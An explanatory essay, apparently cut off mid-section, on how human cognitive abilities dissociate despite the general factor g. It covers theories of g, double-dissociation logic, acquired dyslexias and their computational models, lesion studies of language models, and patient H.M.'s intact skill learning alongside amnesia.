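# How human abilities come apart: brain injury, savants, learning disorders and the reading of uneven AI profiles

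## Why human abilities usually go together, and what counts as coming apart

Healthy adults who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary will probably also be better than average at arithmetic, remembering lists and solving puzzles made of shapes, although these tasks seem to have little in common. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations between nearly all mental tests the positive manifold. The set of abilities that usually occur together may be called the human bundle. It is so familiar that many people expect any capable system, including a machine, to have all of it. A simple explanation for the bundle is unitary competence, the idea that performance on many different tasks reflects one underlying ability.

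The pattern has exceptions. Brain injury can take away one skill and spare others that usually go with it, a few people with severe disabilities can calculate calendar dates in seconds, and some bright children have great trouble learning to read. What we can conclude from these cases depends on how closely abilities usually go together and how large a gap between two of them has to be to be meaningful.

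In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman measured how closely abilities go together. He tested children at a village school in Berkshire and boys at a preparatory school for Harrow, asking them, for instance, which of two tones was higher, and compared the results with examination marks or teachers' rankings. At the preparatory school he compared six measures: classics, French, English, mathematics, pitch discrimination and musical talent. All fifteen pairs were positively correlated. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the correlations ranged from 0.40, between musical talent and pitch discrimination, to 0.83, between classics and French. Oddly, musical talent correlated more closely with mathematics (0.51) than with pitch discrimination.

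Spearman then corrected the correlations for measurement error, which lowers them, and got 1.01 in one school and 1.04 in the other. He concluded that what the intellectual tests have in common is identical to what the sensory tests have in common. But a true correlation cannot exceed 1, so these figures mostly reflect how imprecise estimates from two dozen children are.

He was more careful about individuals. He remarked in a footnote that the best musician in the school was "far from standing high intellectually". This did not trouble him, because a correlation is only a tendency, and "so far from excluding deviations, it proclaims them". The size of the correlation can also be used to estimate how common these deviations should be. If two abilities correlate at 0.5 and scores follow the bell curve, then among people two standard deviations above average on one ability (roughly the top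 2 per cent), about one in eight is below average on the other.

### The general factor and its explanations

The modern version of Spearman's idea is the general factor, or g, the single statistical dimension that best summarises the positive correlations in a set of tests. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, report that it usually accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in human test scores. Krakauer (2026) gives the same range in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, a search for a similar factor across AI models. If ten tests all correlate with one another at r, the general factor accounts for (1 + 9r)/10 of the variance, so a share of 40 to 60 per cent corresponds to correlations between about 0.33 and 0.56. Narrower abilities and error account for the rest of the variance.

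The statistic g is well established. General factors from independently built test batteries correlate above 0.95, as Krakauer notes, and scores on g predict school achievement and job performance. Psychologists disagree about what produces it. van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, illustrate two possibilities with thermometers and economic indexes. Thermometer readings correlate because one real quantity, the temperature, affects them all. An economic index also summarises many figures that move together, but a high index does not cause companies to prosper. Krakauer therefore separates psychometric g, the statistic, from psychological g, a mental capacity that would cause the correlations. Psychologists have proposed at least four mechanisms that would produce the statistic, and only one of them includes the capacity.

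One explanation is that all these abilities draw on a single common ability, known as g. Spearman later described it as mental energy, and his successors have suggested processing speed, brain size or working memory, the capacity to hold and manipulate information for a few seconds. Van der Maas and colleagues object that a century of research has brought no agreement on which of these g is. If performance depended on g alone, damage to it would lower every score, though scores on harder tests might fall further. But Spearman thought each activity also depended on a factor specific to it. He estimated the ratio of the common factor to the specific one at 99 to 1 in classics and 49 to 51 in music, so a person could lose much of their musical ability while keeping their other abilities.

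Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, challenged Spearman in 1916 with a model that has no common ability. He supposed that the mind contains many small elements, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a sample of them. If there are a hundred independent bonds and each test uses sixty at random, two tests will share thirty-six on average. Their scores will then correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6, even though no bond has to serve every test. The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck later objected that a lesion (damage to part of the brain) should then cause general impairment, whereas some patients have very specific impairments. This objection counts against purely random sampling, but much less against a model in which bonds come in groups that serve particular kinds of task.

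Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed a structure of that sort, called process overlap theory, in 2016. As Conway and colleagues set it out, a test item typically calls on some general processes, which control attention, and on others specific to one domain, such as words or space. Strength in one spatial process can make up for weakness in another, but not for a failure of attention, so the chances of success in the different domains multiply. A person who gets the attentional and spatial parts of a puzzle right nine times in ten each solves 81 per cent of the puzzles. If an injury cuts success on the attentional part to three in ten, the rate falls to 27 per cent, and even perfect spatial skill would raise it only to 30. Scores on verbal tests that need the same attention will fall too, though an injury to the spatial processes alone should leave them unchanged. In *What Is IQ?*, Kovacs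 and Conway use the theory to explain the positive manifold without any general intelligence.

The remaining explanation places the cause in childhood. van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, borrowed a model from ecology, where species in a lake can flourish together because each benefits the others. Better short-term memory helps a child to develop better strategies, for example, and better strategies make short-term memory more efficient. In their model of this mutualism, each ability grows as follows:

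$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1-\frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{M_{ij}\,x_j\,x_i}{K_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the level of ability i, $a_i$ its growth rate, $K_i$ the limit that its own resources set, and $M_{ij}$ the strength of the boost it receives from ability j. When growth stops, the left side is zero and the equation reduces to

$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j\neq i} M_{ij}\,x_j$$

Each adult ability therefore settles at its own limit plus a contribution from the others. Even if the limits are unrelated to one another across people, adult scores will correlate, because a child with a high limit in one ability gains a little in many others.

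On this account, one ability may depend on another only during learning. Short-term memory matters while someone is acquiring a skill but may play no part once the skill is automatic. Injury in an adult could therefore remove one ability and spare another, even if the two correlate highly in the population. This also seems to imply that the same injury would do wider harm in a small child, who is still learning such skills.

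The evidence for mutualism is mixed. If abilities start out unrelated and boost one another, the general factor should grow stronger during childhood. In *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013), Gignac tested this in 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90 and found only a weak rise up to about age ten. He attributed much or all of that rise to differences in the number of subtests. Ren and colleagues reported in 2026 that associative learning and the ability to reason about new problems strengthened each other in 160 Chinese schoolchildren tested three times. *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, a reply based on simulated reanalyses, disputes that conclusion. Correlations alone will not settle the question because, as van der Maas and colleagues point out, a mutualism model with equal interactions and a one-factor model with equal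 loadings imply exactly the same correlations.

The choice among these explanations has only a limited bearing on whether abilities can separate. Mutualism and process overlap both predict that some abilities will fail alone. A common ability is compatible with such failures if specific factors exist beside it. Random sampling fits them badly, but only the strictest form of unitary competence, which allows no specific factors, rules them out.

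### Single and double dissociations

Neuropsychologists, who study the mind through the effects of brain damage, call a separation of this kind a dissociation. A patient shows a single dissociation when he or she does badly on task A and normally, or at least much better, on task B. This does not prove that the two tasks depend on different mental processes, because task A may just be harder. Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes*, illustrate the problem by comparing running with walking. Many people who walk normally can hardly run, because running demands more of the same legs and lungs. A mental process working at half its capacity may likewise be good enough for an easy task but not for a hard one.

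In a double dissociation, one person does badly on task A and well on task B, and another does the reverse. For example, people with a broken leg can throw but not run, and people with a broken throwing arm can run but not throw. A difference in difficulty between the tasks cannot explain both cases. If running were just a more demanding version of throwing, nobody would lose the ability to throw and still be able to run, just as nobody, presumably, can run but not walk.

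The argument depends on the assumption that having more of a shared process never makes performance on either task worse. Kadlec and van Rooij examine the role of such assumptions in *Beyond Existence*. If a process may affect performance in any way, even a stronger pattern than the double dissociation is compatible with a single process. Researchers also dispute whether a double dissociation reveals modules, which are parts of a mind or network that each do one job and that damage can knock out separately. Chater and Ganis describe a simple memory circuit in which a double dissociation points to the wrong modules.

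### How large a gap counts

Psychologists need a common scale to say that a patient did "much better" on one task than on another. They use z-scores, which give a person's result in standard deviations above or below the average of a reference group. Under a common rule of thumb, a patient had a dissociation if one score fell below a cut-off for impairment and the other stayed above it. With the cut-off at −1.64, below which the lowest 5 per cent of healthy people score, a patient with scores of −1.7 and −1.6 would qualify, although the scores are practically the same.

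The neuropsychologist John Crawford, the statistician Paul Garthwaite and their colleagues proposed criteria that also test the difference between a patient's scores on two tasks. A classical dissociation requires a deficit on one task, a score within normal limits on the other, and a gap between them that is significantly larger than the gaps healthy people show. A strong dissociation requires deficits on both tasks and a significant gap. *Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations* (2005) simulated patients with equal deficits on two tasks. The conventional rule very often misclassified these patients as having a dissociation, while Crawford and Garthwaite's criteria kept such errors to an acceptable rate, even when the healthy scores did not follow a bell curve.

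Suppose a patient scores −3.0 on one task and −0.2 on another, and the two tasks correlate at 0.6 in healthy people. The size of the gap, relative to healthy people's gaps, is

$$z_D = \frac{z_A - z_B}{\sqrt{2-2r}} = \frac{-3.0-(-0.2)}{\sqrt{2-1.2}} = \frac{-2.8}{0.894} \approx -3.1$$

The denominator is the standard deviation of the difference between two z-scores. Each score contributes a variance of 1, and the correlation subtracts 2r. Fewer than two healthy people in a thousand have a gap of 3.1 standard deviations in either direction, so this patient meets the classical criterion. Someone with scores of −5.0 and −2.2 has the same gap but deficits on both tasks, which makes the dissociation strong rather than classical. If the two tasks did not correlate at all, the gap of 2.8 would be only 2.0 standard deviations, and about one healthy person in twenty would have a gap at least that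 large. A given gap is therefore more informative when the two abilities are more closely correlated in the population.

Two cautions apply to almost every published case. First, researchers often compare a patient with ten or so controls, and so few people give only a rough estimate of the healthy average and spread. Crawford and his colleagues therefore treat the controls as a small sample and use the t distribution, which has thicker tails than the bell curve. With ten controls, a score of −3.0 becomes a t value of about −2.9, and the estimated proportion of healthy people who would do worse rises from about 0.1 to about 0.9 per cent. The test for a gap between two of the patient's scores needs a similar correction. Second, ten tasks make 45 pairs, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold a healthy person will show a statistically significant gap on about two of them. A gap that researchers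 notice only afterwards is therefore weaker evidence than one they predicted in advance.

*Simple dissociations for a higher-powered neuropsychology* argues that a dissociation logically requires only a significant difference between tasks, and that also requiring a clear deficit causes researchers to miss real dissociations. Someone who scores +1.5 and −1.4 on the two tasks in the example has a gap of 3.2 standard deviations but no deficit by the 5 per cent cut-off. That person may be of little interest to a clinician looking for damage, but the gap seems to count if the question is whether two performances can separate.

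### Three claims that need different evidence

The thesis examined here is that human abilities tend to go together but don't have to. One well-measured exception is enough to show that they don't have to, and it is compatible with the general tendency. But it shows only that someone can perform well on one task and badly on another, even when performance on the two usually goes together. People discussing brain damage often infer from such cases that the mind has separate modules or that there is no general factor, but neither conclusion follows.

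A claim about modules is a claim about the mechanisms that produce performance. Many people can walk but not run, even though walking and running don't each have their own module. Anyone who argues for separate modules therefore has to rule out other explanations, such as one task being harder than the other, and should preferably say something about the mechanism.

The general factor is a pattern in a population's scores, so one patient barely changes it. If two tasks correlate at 0.600 in a thousand healthy adults, adding the patient with scores of −3.0 and −0.2 lowers the correlation to about 0.598. A strong general factor is also not evidence against modules. Van der Maas and colleagues warn that one factor in the scores does not imply one intelligence module in the brain, and their mutualism model produces such a factor from processes that start out entirely unrelated.

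## Two kinds of reading disorder and the argument over double dissociation

Readers of English use two different skills. They can sound out a regular word such as "mint", or an invented one such as "slint", from the usual sounds of its letters, but they have to know that "pint" rhymes with neither. Most literate adults do both without effort. After a brain injury, some people can do only one, and the resulting pair of reading disorders has become a standard example of a double dissociation.

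People with surface dyslexia read regular and invented words well but regularise irregular ones, so they pronounce "pint" to rhyme with "mint". Rosaleen McCarthy and Elizabeth Warrington described such a patient, K.T., in 1986. K.T. read invented words and common regular words almost perfectly, but got only 47 per cent of common irregular words and 26 per cent of rare irregular words right. People with phonological dyslexia read familiar words, regular or not, but fail on invented ones. W.B., a patient Elaine Funnell described in 1983, read about 85 to 90 per cent of familiar words aloud but none of twenty invented words. Both patients had learned to read before their brains were damaged, unlike children with developmental dyslexia.

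### Coltheart's two routes

The psychologist Max Coltheart explained both disorders with a model in which print leads to speech by two routes. The philosopher Martin Davies describes the model in *Double Dissociation* (2010). The reader first identifies the letters. On the lexical route, the letters activate a whole word in a store of known spellings, which activates an entry in a store of known pronunciations. The non-lexical route, which contains no words, divides the letters into graphemes (letters or groups of letters that stand for one sound, such as "th") and converts each grapheme to a sound by rule. Both routes end in the same set of sound units.

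The two routes give the same pronunciation for "mint", but only the lexical route gives the right one for "pint", and only the non-lexical route gives any for "slint". Damage to the lexical route should therefore cause surface dyslexia, and damage to the non-lexical route should cause phonological dyslexia.

Coltheart and his colleagues later turned the model into a working program and reproduced the performance of patients of both kinds by changing its settings. They could just as easily produce a reader who regularises every irregular word and reads everything else perfectly, although no known patient is like that. Coltheart replied that this is a question about the brain, because an injury may be unable to destroy one route without touching the other. The reply is reasonable, but a model without assumptions about the brain only allows for injuries that separate the two routes and does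 not predict that they will ever occur.

### Networks without a dictionary

The case for two routes rested on the assumption that no single mechanism could pronounce both irregular and invented words. Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland challenged this in 1989 with an artificial neural network, a set of simple units joined by connections whose strengths change during training. It had no dictionary or rules. After training on 2,897 one-syllable words, it pronounced more than 97 per cent of them correctly, but it was worse than healthy adults at invented words. David Plaut and colleagues largely removed that weakness in 1996 by coding the input as graphemes and the output as single speech sounds. Their network pronounced all 2,998 of its training words correctly and read invented words about as well as adults do.

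A single mechanism can therefore acquire both skills. It is harder to explain how it could lose only one of them, because if a network can master "pint" unaided, it is not obvious why damage would cause surface dyslexia. Plaut and his colleagues proposed that a second pathway, which runs from spelling to sound through the word's meaning, shares the work as a person learns to read. If meaning helps with "pint", the direct pathway from spelling to sound never has to learn the word fully, so the reader may mispronounce it after damage to the pathway through meaning. Supporters of this "triangle model" (its corners are spelling, sound and meaning) suggest that phonological dyslexia comes from damage either to the direct pathway or to the representation of sounds, which is less stable for invented words.

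So the 1996 network did not produce both dyslexias on its own, and the triangle model has two routes, like Coltheart's. The remaining disagreement is about what each route does. In Coltheart's model, each route is needed for one kind of word and useless for the other. In the triangle model, the direct pathway reads both irregular and invented words, so the two disorders do not come from damage to two single-task modules.

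Plaut's clearest demonstration of a double dissociation without such modules, from 1995, compared reading concrete words with reading abstract words. His network turned spelling into meaning in two steps. Feed-forward connections produced a rough version of the meaning, and a loop of "clean-up" connections then refined it. Every word used both sets of connections. When Plaut removed 20 per cent of the connections between the spelling units and the next layer, the network read abstract words much worse than concrete ones. When he removed 70 per cent of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, it read concrete words worse than abstract ones.

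Concrete words have more features of meaning than abstract words, and these features tend to occur together, so training gives the clean-up loop a stronger pull towards their exact meanings. The loop can therefore correct a poor first approximation of a concrete word's meaning, but damage to the loop impairs concrete words more than abstract ones. Both patterns also occur in patients, with some reading concrete words better than abstract ones and others showing the reverse.

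Christopher Kello and colleagues came closer to reproducing the two dyslexias in 2005 by changing one number in a trained network, the gain, which multiplies the input to its middle units. The network did better on new items than on exceptions when the gain was low, and the reverse when it was high. It had learned its items at an intermediate gain, and changing the gain in either direction made it perform worse. This appears to break the rule that more of a resource never hurts.

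### Small networks and blistered hands

Almost any network may show double dissociations if researchers damage it in enough ways. In *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, Bullinaria and Chater (1993) tested networks far too simple to resemble a reader. A typical one had 8 inputs, 16 middle units and 8 outputs. It learned to copy a string of eight zeros and ones, but to flip the last three digits when the first four were all the same. Copying was the rule for 224 strings, and the other 32 were exceptions. Rescaling all the connections caused errors on 97 per cent of the exceptions and none of the rule-following strings. Cutting one particular connection caused errors on 41.5 per cent of the rule-following strings and none of the exceptions.

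These results do not generalise well, because in such a small network a single connection can matter a great deal without having any identifiable function. Bullinaria reports in *Dissociation in Connectionist Systems* that the double dissociations became single ones when he and Chater made the networks larger. Only the exceptions were then especially vulnerable to damage, because regular items reinforce one another during training and the network learns them more securely. On balance this supports Coltheart, since a large undivided network seems to produce something like surface dyslexia quite naturally, but patients such as W.B. remain hard to explain.

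Bullinaria also found an apparent double dissociation that comes purely from the amount of damage. Suppose that mild damage leaves one patient with 90 per cent on task A and 70 on task B, while severe damage leaves another with 20 and 40. Each does better on a different task, but the second patient is worse at both, and damage to a single system could produce all four scores if performance on A holds up at first and then collapses. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice therefore argued in 1988 that researchers must also check that each patient does better than the other on one of the tasks. K.T. and W.B. seem to meet this requirement, since K.T. was far better at invented words and W.B.'s score on familiar words was nearly twice K.T.'s score on common irregular ones.

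Even a pair of patients who pass this test may not have damage to two separate systems. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003), imagines two athletes with blisters. One got them from throwing the javelin and can still put the shot, and the other has the opposite problem. Both events use practically the whole body, including the same hand, but they press on slightly different patches of skin. Someone who could see only the flying javelins and shots might wrongly infer two motor systems. Similarly, one person may be allergic to prawns and another to peanuts, though everybody digests both foods with the same system.

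In Chater's last example, two tasks dissociate even though they normally use the same abilities. People usually stand up and use their right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. Someone with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left but cannot write, while someone with injured legs can write sitting down but cannot reach the fruit. The tasks dissociate only because they have different back-up strategies. This matters for brain injury because patients often have months or years to find such strategies.

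Dunn and Kirsner (2003), in *What can we infer from double dissociations?*, returned to a problem they had first analysed in 1988. Their earlier answer was to look for a stronger pattern, the reversed association, which needs at least three patients or conditions. Between some of them, scores on the two tasks rise together, and between others, one score rises while the other falls. A single process cannot produce this pattern if increasing it always raises or always lowers a given score. Under that assumption, the pattern is evidence for at least two processes, but it does not show what they do or how much the tasks share.

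### A disease that affects meaning and reading together

Arguments from single patients also depend on which patients get into the literature. Goldberg (1995), in *Rise and Fall of Modular Orthodoxy*, complained that strong dissociations are rare and argued that researchers should consider all the effects of a lesion, not only the most selective ones. A large series of patients can show which deficits usually occur together.

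Anna Woollams and colleagues published such a series in 2007. They collected 100 sets of reading scores from 51 people with semantic dementia, a progressive disease that destroys knowledge of what words and objects mean. If the triangle model is right, these people should develop surface dyslexia, because they are losing the pathway that helps them read irregular words. Nearly all of them did. A combined measure of their semantic knowledge accounted for half the variance in how well they read rare irregular words. Three people at first read such words normally despite a moderate loss of semantic knowledge, but all three developed surface dyslexia as the disease advanced.

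Coltheart and his colleagues answered that the two deficits occur together only because the disease damages neighbouring brain areas, one for meaning and one for the store of words. They pointed to many reports of people with semantic impairments who read even rare irregular words accurately. Woollams and colleagues attribute such cases to differences between readers before the illness, when some may have relied less on meaning than others. Coltheart calls this explanation circular, because nobody measured these people's reliance on meaning while they were healthy. The three late cases do not settle the matter either, because on Coltheart's account a spreading disease would also eventually reach the neighbouring area. The series does show that the two deficits are closely associated in this disease, which the triangle model predicts and Coltheart's model has to explain separately.

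### Best explanation, not proof

Davies thinks much of this argument is aimed at a position that hardly anyone held. Critics had shown that a double dissociation does not logically imply separate modules, but no evidence in science logically implies the theory that explains it. In his view, neuropsychologists infer the best available explanation. When the only alternatives were diagrams of boxes and arrows, they settled on separate boxes almost by default. The networks made the inference harder by adding serious alternative explanations.

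He expresses the inference with Bayes' theorem. If $T_2$ is a theory with two routes, $T_1$ a theory with one, and $D$ the double dissociation, then

$$\frac{P(T_2\mid D)}{P(T_1\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid T_2)}{P(D\mid T_1)}\times\frac{P(T_2)}{P(T_1)}$$

The evidence favours two routes to the extent that it is more likely with two routes than with one. A 2006 experiment by Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow can be used to estimate how likely a double dissociation is with one route. They trained a single network to form plurals and past tenses, then made 13,720 damaged copies, removing a random 1 per cent of the connections from each. In 126 copies, accuracy on irregular verbs fell to half its original level or less, while accuracy on regular verbs stayed at 95 per cent or more. One copy showed the reverse. The chance that two copies picked at random form a double dissociation is therefore 2 × (126/13,720)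 × (1/13,720), or about 1.3 in a million.

This makes the single network look like a poor explanation, but researchers publish unusual cases rather than a random sample of patients, and an unusual pair did turn up among 13,720 damaged networks. How often each half of the pattern occurs may be more informative. One half was over a hundred times rarer than the other in the single network, but there is no particular reason to expect such a large imbalance in a system with two routes.

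The location of the injuries can also help. Davies gives a toy example, with invented numbers, in which a double dissociation between two patients has a probability of 0.001 if one system does both tasks. If two systems do them, the probability depends on where the systems are. It is still 0.001 if they are spread over the whole brain. If they are in two different places, it is 0.1 for patients with injuries in different places and zero for patients with injuries in the same place. If all these possibilities are equally likely, the average for two systems is 0.0255, so a double dissociation favours two systems over one by 25.5 to 1. Once scans show that the injuries are in different places, the ratio rises to 50.5 to 1. This increase depends on the assumption that a given system is in the same place in different people.

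The dispute does not change the behavioural finding that literate adults can normally read both irregular and invented words, and that injury can take away either ability. Every model in the debate has to account for this. It is also fairly safe to conclude that the two tasks do not depend on a single resource that patients simply have more or less of. A dedicated module for each task is only one possible explanation. Both leading models now have two routes but divide the work between them differently, and patients like K.T. and W.B. are compatible with either model.

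### Language models with parts disabled

Researchers have recently repeated these experiments on language models, which learn to predict text and were not built to imitate patients. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) tested five models with about a billion parameters each. The layers of these models contain attention components, which move information between positions in a text, and feed-forward components, which process it at each position. The team set between a quarter and all of the weights in one component of one layer to zero, then gave the model prompts from a text-only test for aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Another language model checked the 112,426 outputs for symptoms.

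Damage to feed-forward components led to more vague, formulaic and off-topic text, while damage to attention led to relatively more errors in word form and fluency. The difference was reliable but small. Unclear meaning, the most characteristic symptom of feed-forward damage, was only about two percentage points more common after such damage than the average for all lesions. Grammatical and semantic symptoms were most common after damage to early layers, and problems with fluency and word form were most common after damage to layers somewhat past the middle.

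The damaged models did not resemble patients much. Of 6,000 samples from people with and without aphasia, 45 per cent had unclear meaning and 11 per cent contained repetition loops, compared with 14 and 43 per cent of the models' samples. Of 306 human texts that clinicians had annotated, 50 fitted a classical aphasic syndrome, but none of 255 model texts did. Roll and colleagues deny that the models have aphasia or that their components correspond to brain areas. They add that their decoding method encourages repetition and that zeroing weights may put a model into states that never occurred in training. In a model with seven billion parameters, damage to a single layer caused no detectable symptoms.

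Other teams have looked for the parts of a model whose loss imitates a particular syndrome. They usually study Broca's aphasia, which makes speech halting and ungrammatical, or Wernicke's aphasia, which leaves speech fluent but makes it hard to understand. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained models on transcripts from each group of patients and identified the units that contributed most. They then disabled these units, up to 2 per cent of the total, in the original models. This lowered scores on a text version of the Western Aphasia Battery, a standard clinical test, more than random damage did.

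In an ordinary model, the Broca and Wernicke lesions ended up about equally harmful. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through a few of its many specialised sub-networks, the Wernicke lesion lowered the total score faster. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the functions are more separable in the mixture-of-experts model. But a faster fall in the total score shows only a difference in severity, which is not enough to establish a double dissociation.

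*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) is a more direct test, and the syndromes did not separate. A search of eleven models found sets of attention heads (the parallel units in an attention layer) whose removal made a model retell Cinderella or describe making a sandwich in the style of a chosen syndrome. The Broca and Wernicke sets typically shared about half the heads of the smaller set, and the total overlap was three times what chance would give. On new prompts the damaged models still wrote badly, but only 1 of 184 answers showed the intended syndrome. One model could no longer tell the story but still answered that it knew it, which proves little because saying yes is much easier than telling a story.

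Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, report a closer match with the brain. They added noise to single layers of a 13-billion-parameter model, recorded its mistakes in naming pictures and completing sentences, and used data from stroke patients to predict which brain injury would cause such mistakes. In about two thirds of conditions, the predicted injury was more like those of patients with similar errors than those of randomly chosen patients. This test seems too easy, because the prediction formula came from the same patients and a made-up set of errors within the human range would probably pass too. Fridriksson and colleagues say the match leaves open whether the model and the brain are organised similarly inside, and they found far fewer errors of sound in the model. Two of them have ownership interests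 in companies with patents on the method.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed a method from brain imaging to find units that specialise in language. In 18 models, they identified the units that responded more strongly to sentences than to lists of invented words. Disabling these units badly impaired performance on language tasks, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen units did not. The units are therefore necessary for language in these models. To show that language can be impaired separately from other abilities, one would also need a non-language task of comparable difficulty that the damaged model still performs well.

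## Patient H.M.: learning skills without remembering the lessons

After a brain operation in 1953, Henry Molaison (1926–2008), whom researchers called H.M. while he was alive, could learn new skills but could not remember practising them. Most people who learn a skill also remember the practice, which makes the skill and the memory look like products of one ability to learn.

Molaison (H.M.) had severe epilepsy that heavy medication did not control. When he was 27, the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both temporal lobes, including most of the amygdala and much of the hippocampus, a long curved structure deep in each lobe. Scoville and Milner (1957) reported in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* that Molaison's seizures became less disabling, but that he no longer recognised the hospital staff or found his way to the bathroom. At home he read the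 same magazines over and over, and half an hour after lunch he could not remember having eaten.

His IQ rose from 104 before the operation to 112 about twenty months after it, perhaps because he was having fewer seizures. His memory quotient, on a scale that also averages 100, was 67. If both scales have a standard deviation of 15 and correlate at 0.5, this 45-point gap is 3.0 standard deviations, which fewer than three healthy people in a thousand would show. The gap between his intelligence and his lasting memory was probably larger, because the memory scale includes tasks such as repeating digits, which do not require lasting memory.

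Scoville had done similar operations on psychiatric patients, and Brenda Milner, a psychologist from Montreal, tested those who could cooperate. Every patient with damage to the hippocampus on both sides had some memory loss. One of them, a doctor, had an IQ of 122 and a memory quotient of 70. A woman whose operation had spared the hippocampus had a normal memory.

H.M. could still recall his childhood, and he could retain new information for as long as he attended to it. He once remembered the number 584 for at least fifteen minutes by combining its digits in an elaborate scheme. As soon as the conversation moved on, he forgot both the number and the scheme.

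### The star in the mirror

Milner wondered whether H.M. could learn through extensive practice what he could not learn from a single exposure. In an autobiographical essay for the Society for Neuroscience, she recalls taking him two learning tasks and spending three days on them. One was a maze with 28 choice points, in which he had to find and remember the correct route. By the time he reached the end, he had forgotten the beginning. He made no progress in 215 trials, although healthy people of similar age and intelligence learn the maze in fewer than 25.

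In the other task, H.M. traced a path around a five-pointed star, keeping between two outlines, while seeing the star and his hand only in a mirror. Beginners tend to move the wrong way at the points. He did thirty trials over the three days, and his errors fell within each day and from one day to the next, in a typical learning curve. After the last trial, he had no idea that he had done the task before.

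Milner's experiment showed that H.M. learned, but without a comparison group it could not show whether he learned normally. Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues (1993) made that comparison in *Intact acquisition and long-term retention of mirror-tracing skill in Alzheimer's disease*. Amnesic patients acquired the skill and kept it overnight as well as healthy people did, though they remembered little of the sessions. H.M. still had the skill after about a year. Tranel, Damasio and colleagues tested 28 amnesic patients on another motor task, keeping a pointer on a moving target, and all of them learned normally.

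In 1980, Neal Cohen and Larry Squire extended the finding beyond movement. They asked amnesic patients to read words in mirror writing on three consecutive days, and again about three months later. The patients got faster at the same rate as healthy people and kept the skill. Healthy readers gained much more from words that were repeated, because they remembered the words themselves, while the patients were poor at recognising them. Cohen and Squire distinguished between knowing how and knowing that. Psychologists now usually speak of procedural memory for skills and declarative memory for facts and events.

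Besides skills, H.M. could acquire a few facts, though extremely slowly or after years of exposure. *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome* (Milner, Corkin and Teuber, 1968) reports that he could draw an accurate floor plan of the bungalow he had moved into after the operation. When shown a Kennedy half-dollar, he knew whose head it was and that Kennedy had been assassinated. When Milner and her colleagues reduced the maze to a very short path, he learned it in 155 trials and remembered much of it six days later.

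Some of the learning he kept was also weaker than normal. In one test, he looked at increasingly complete drawings of objects until he could name them, then repeated the test an hour later. His errors fell from 21 to 11, a drop of 48 per cent, compared with an average of 78 per cent in ten healthy men. Milner and her colleagues point out that healthy people can remember the objects' names and try them on the incomplete drawings, so their larger gain may come partly from declarative memory.

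### Predicting the weather

H.M. and patients like him provide only a single dissociation, which could arise because remembering an event is harder than improving at a skill. To rule this out, researchers needed people who remember the lessons but do not learn from them. They found them using a game in which players predict rain or sunshine from one, two or three cards out of a set of four. *What Is the Weather Prediction Task Good for?* describes one card that goes with rain 75 per cent of the time, another that goes with sunshine 75 per cent of the time, and two weaker guides, at 57 per cent. Since the same cards can precede either outcome, remembering a single trial helps little.

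Knowlton, Squire and Gluck found in *Probabilistic classification learning in amnesia* that amnesic patients and healthy people at first improved at the same rate, from 50 per cent correct (chance) to about 65 per cent. The healthy people did better only after about fifty trials, possibly because they had begun to remember useful combinations.

In *A neostriatal habit learning system in humans*, Knowlton, Mangels and Squire (1996) also tested patients with Parkinson's disease, which disrupts the neostriatum, a group of structures deep in the brain. The amnesic patients again learned the task normally but had severely impaired memory of the session. The patients with Parkinson's disease remembered the session normally but failed to learn the task. This double dissociation also passes Shallice's check, since each group did better than the other on one of the two measures.

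However, the effect is small. Normal early learning on this task is only about fifteen percentage points above guessing, so a successful score is not far above a failing one. How the patients learned also matters. *Asking the right questions* points out that success after damage to one system shows that another system can do the task, but not that healthy people normally use that other system for it.

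### Could one memory do both?

Several psychologists think that a single memory system, working less well in amnesia, could produce many of these results. Nosofsky and Zaki (1998) made this case in *Dissociations Between Categorization and Recognition in Amnesic and Normal Individuals*, using a mathematical model of a related 1993 experiment. Amnesic patients in that experiment studied patterns of dots. They sorted new patterns into members and non-members of a category about as well as healthy people did, but were worse at recognising patterns they had seen.

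In the model, a person stores every example and judges a new item by its total similarity to them all. A simple version is

$$S(x)=\sum_i s^{\,d(x,i)}$$

where $d(x,i)$ is the number of features on which the new item $x$ differs from stored example $i$, and $s$, between 0 and 1, is how alike two items seem if they differ on one feature. Poor memory blurs differences, which brings $s$ closer to 1.

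Suppose someone studies five members of a category and then chooses between a new member, which differs from each of the five on one feature, and a non-member, which differs from each on four. If each differing feature multiplies similarity by $s$, the new member's total similarity to the five is $5s$ and the non-member's is $5s^4$. If the chance of choosing an item is proportional to its total, a healthy person with $s = 0.2$ picks the member 99 per cent of the time, and a patient with $s = 0.4$ picks it 94 per cent of the time.

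Now suppose they study five unrelated items that differ from one another on two features. An old item matches itself exactly, so its total is $1 + 4s^2$, while a new item that differs from all five on two features has a total of $5s^2$. The healthy person picks the old item 85 per cent of the time and the patient 67 per cent. The same change in one number lowers the patient's score by 5 points on categories but 18 on recognition, because category members resemble one another and a blurred memory is good enough to sort them.

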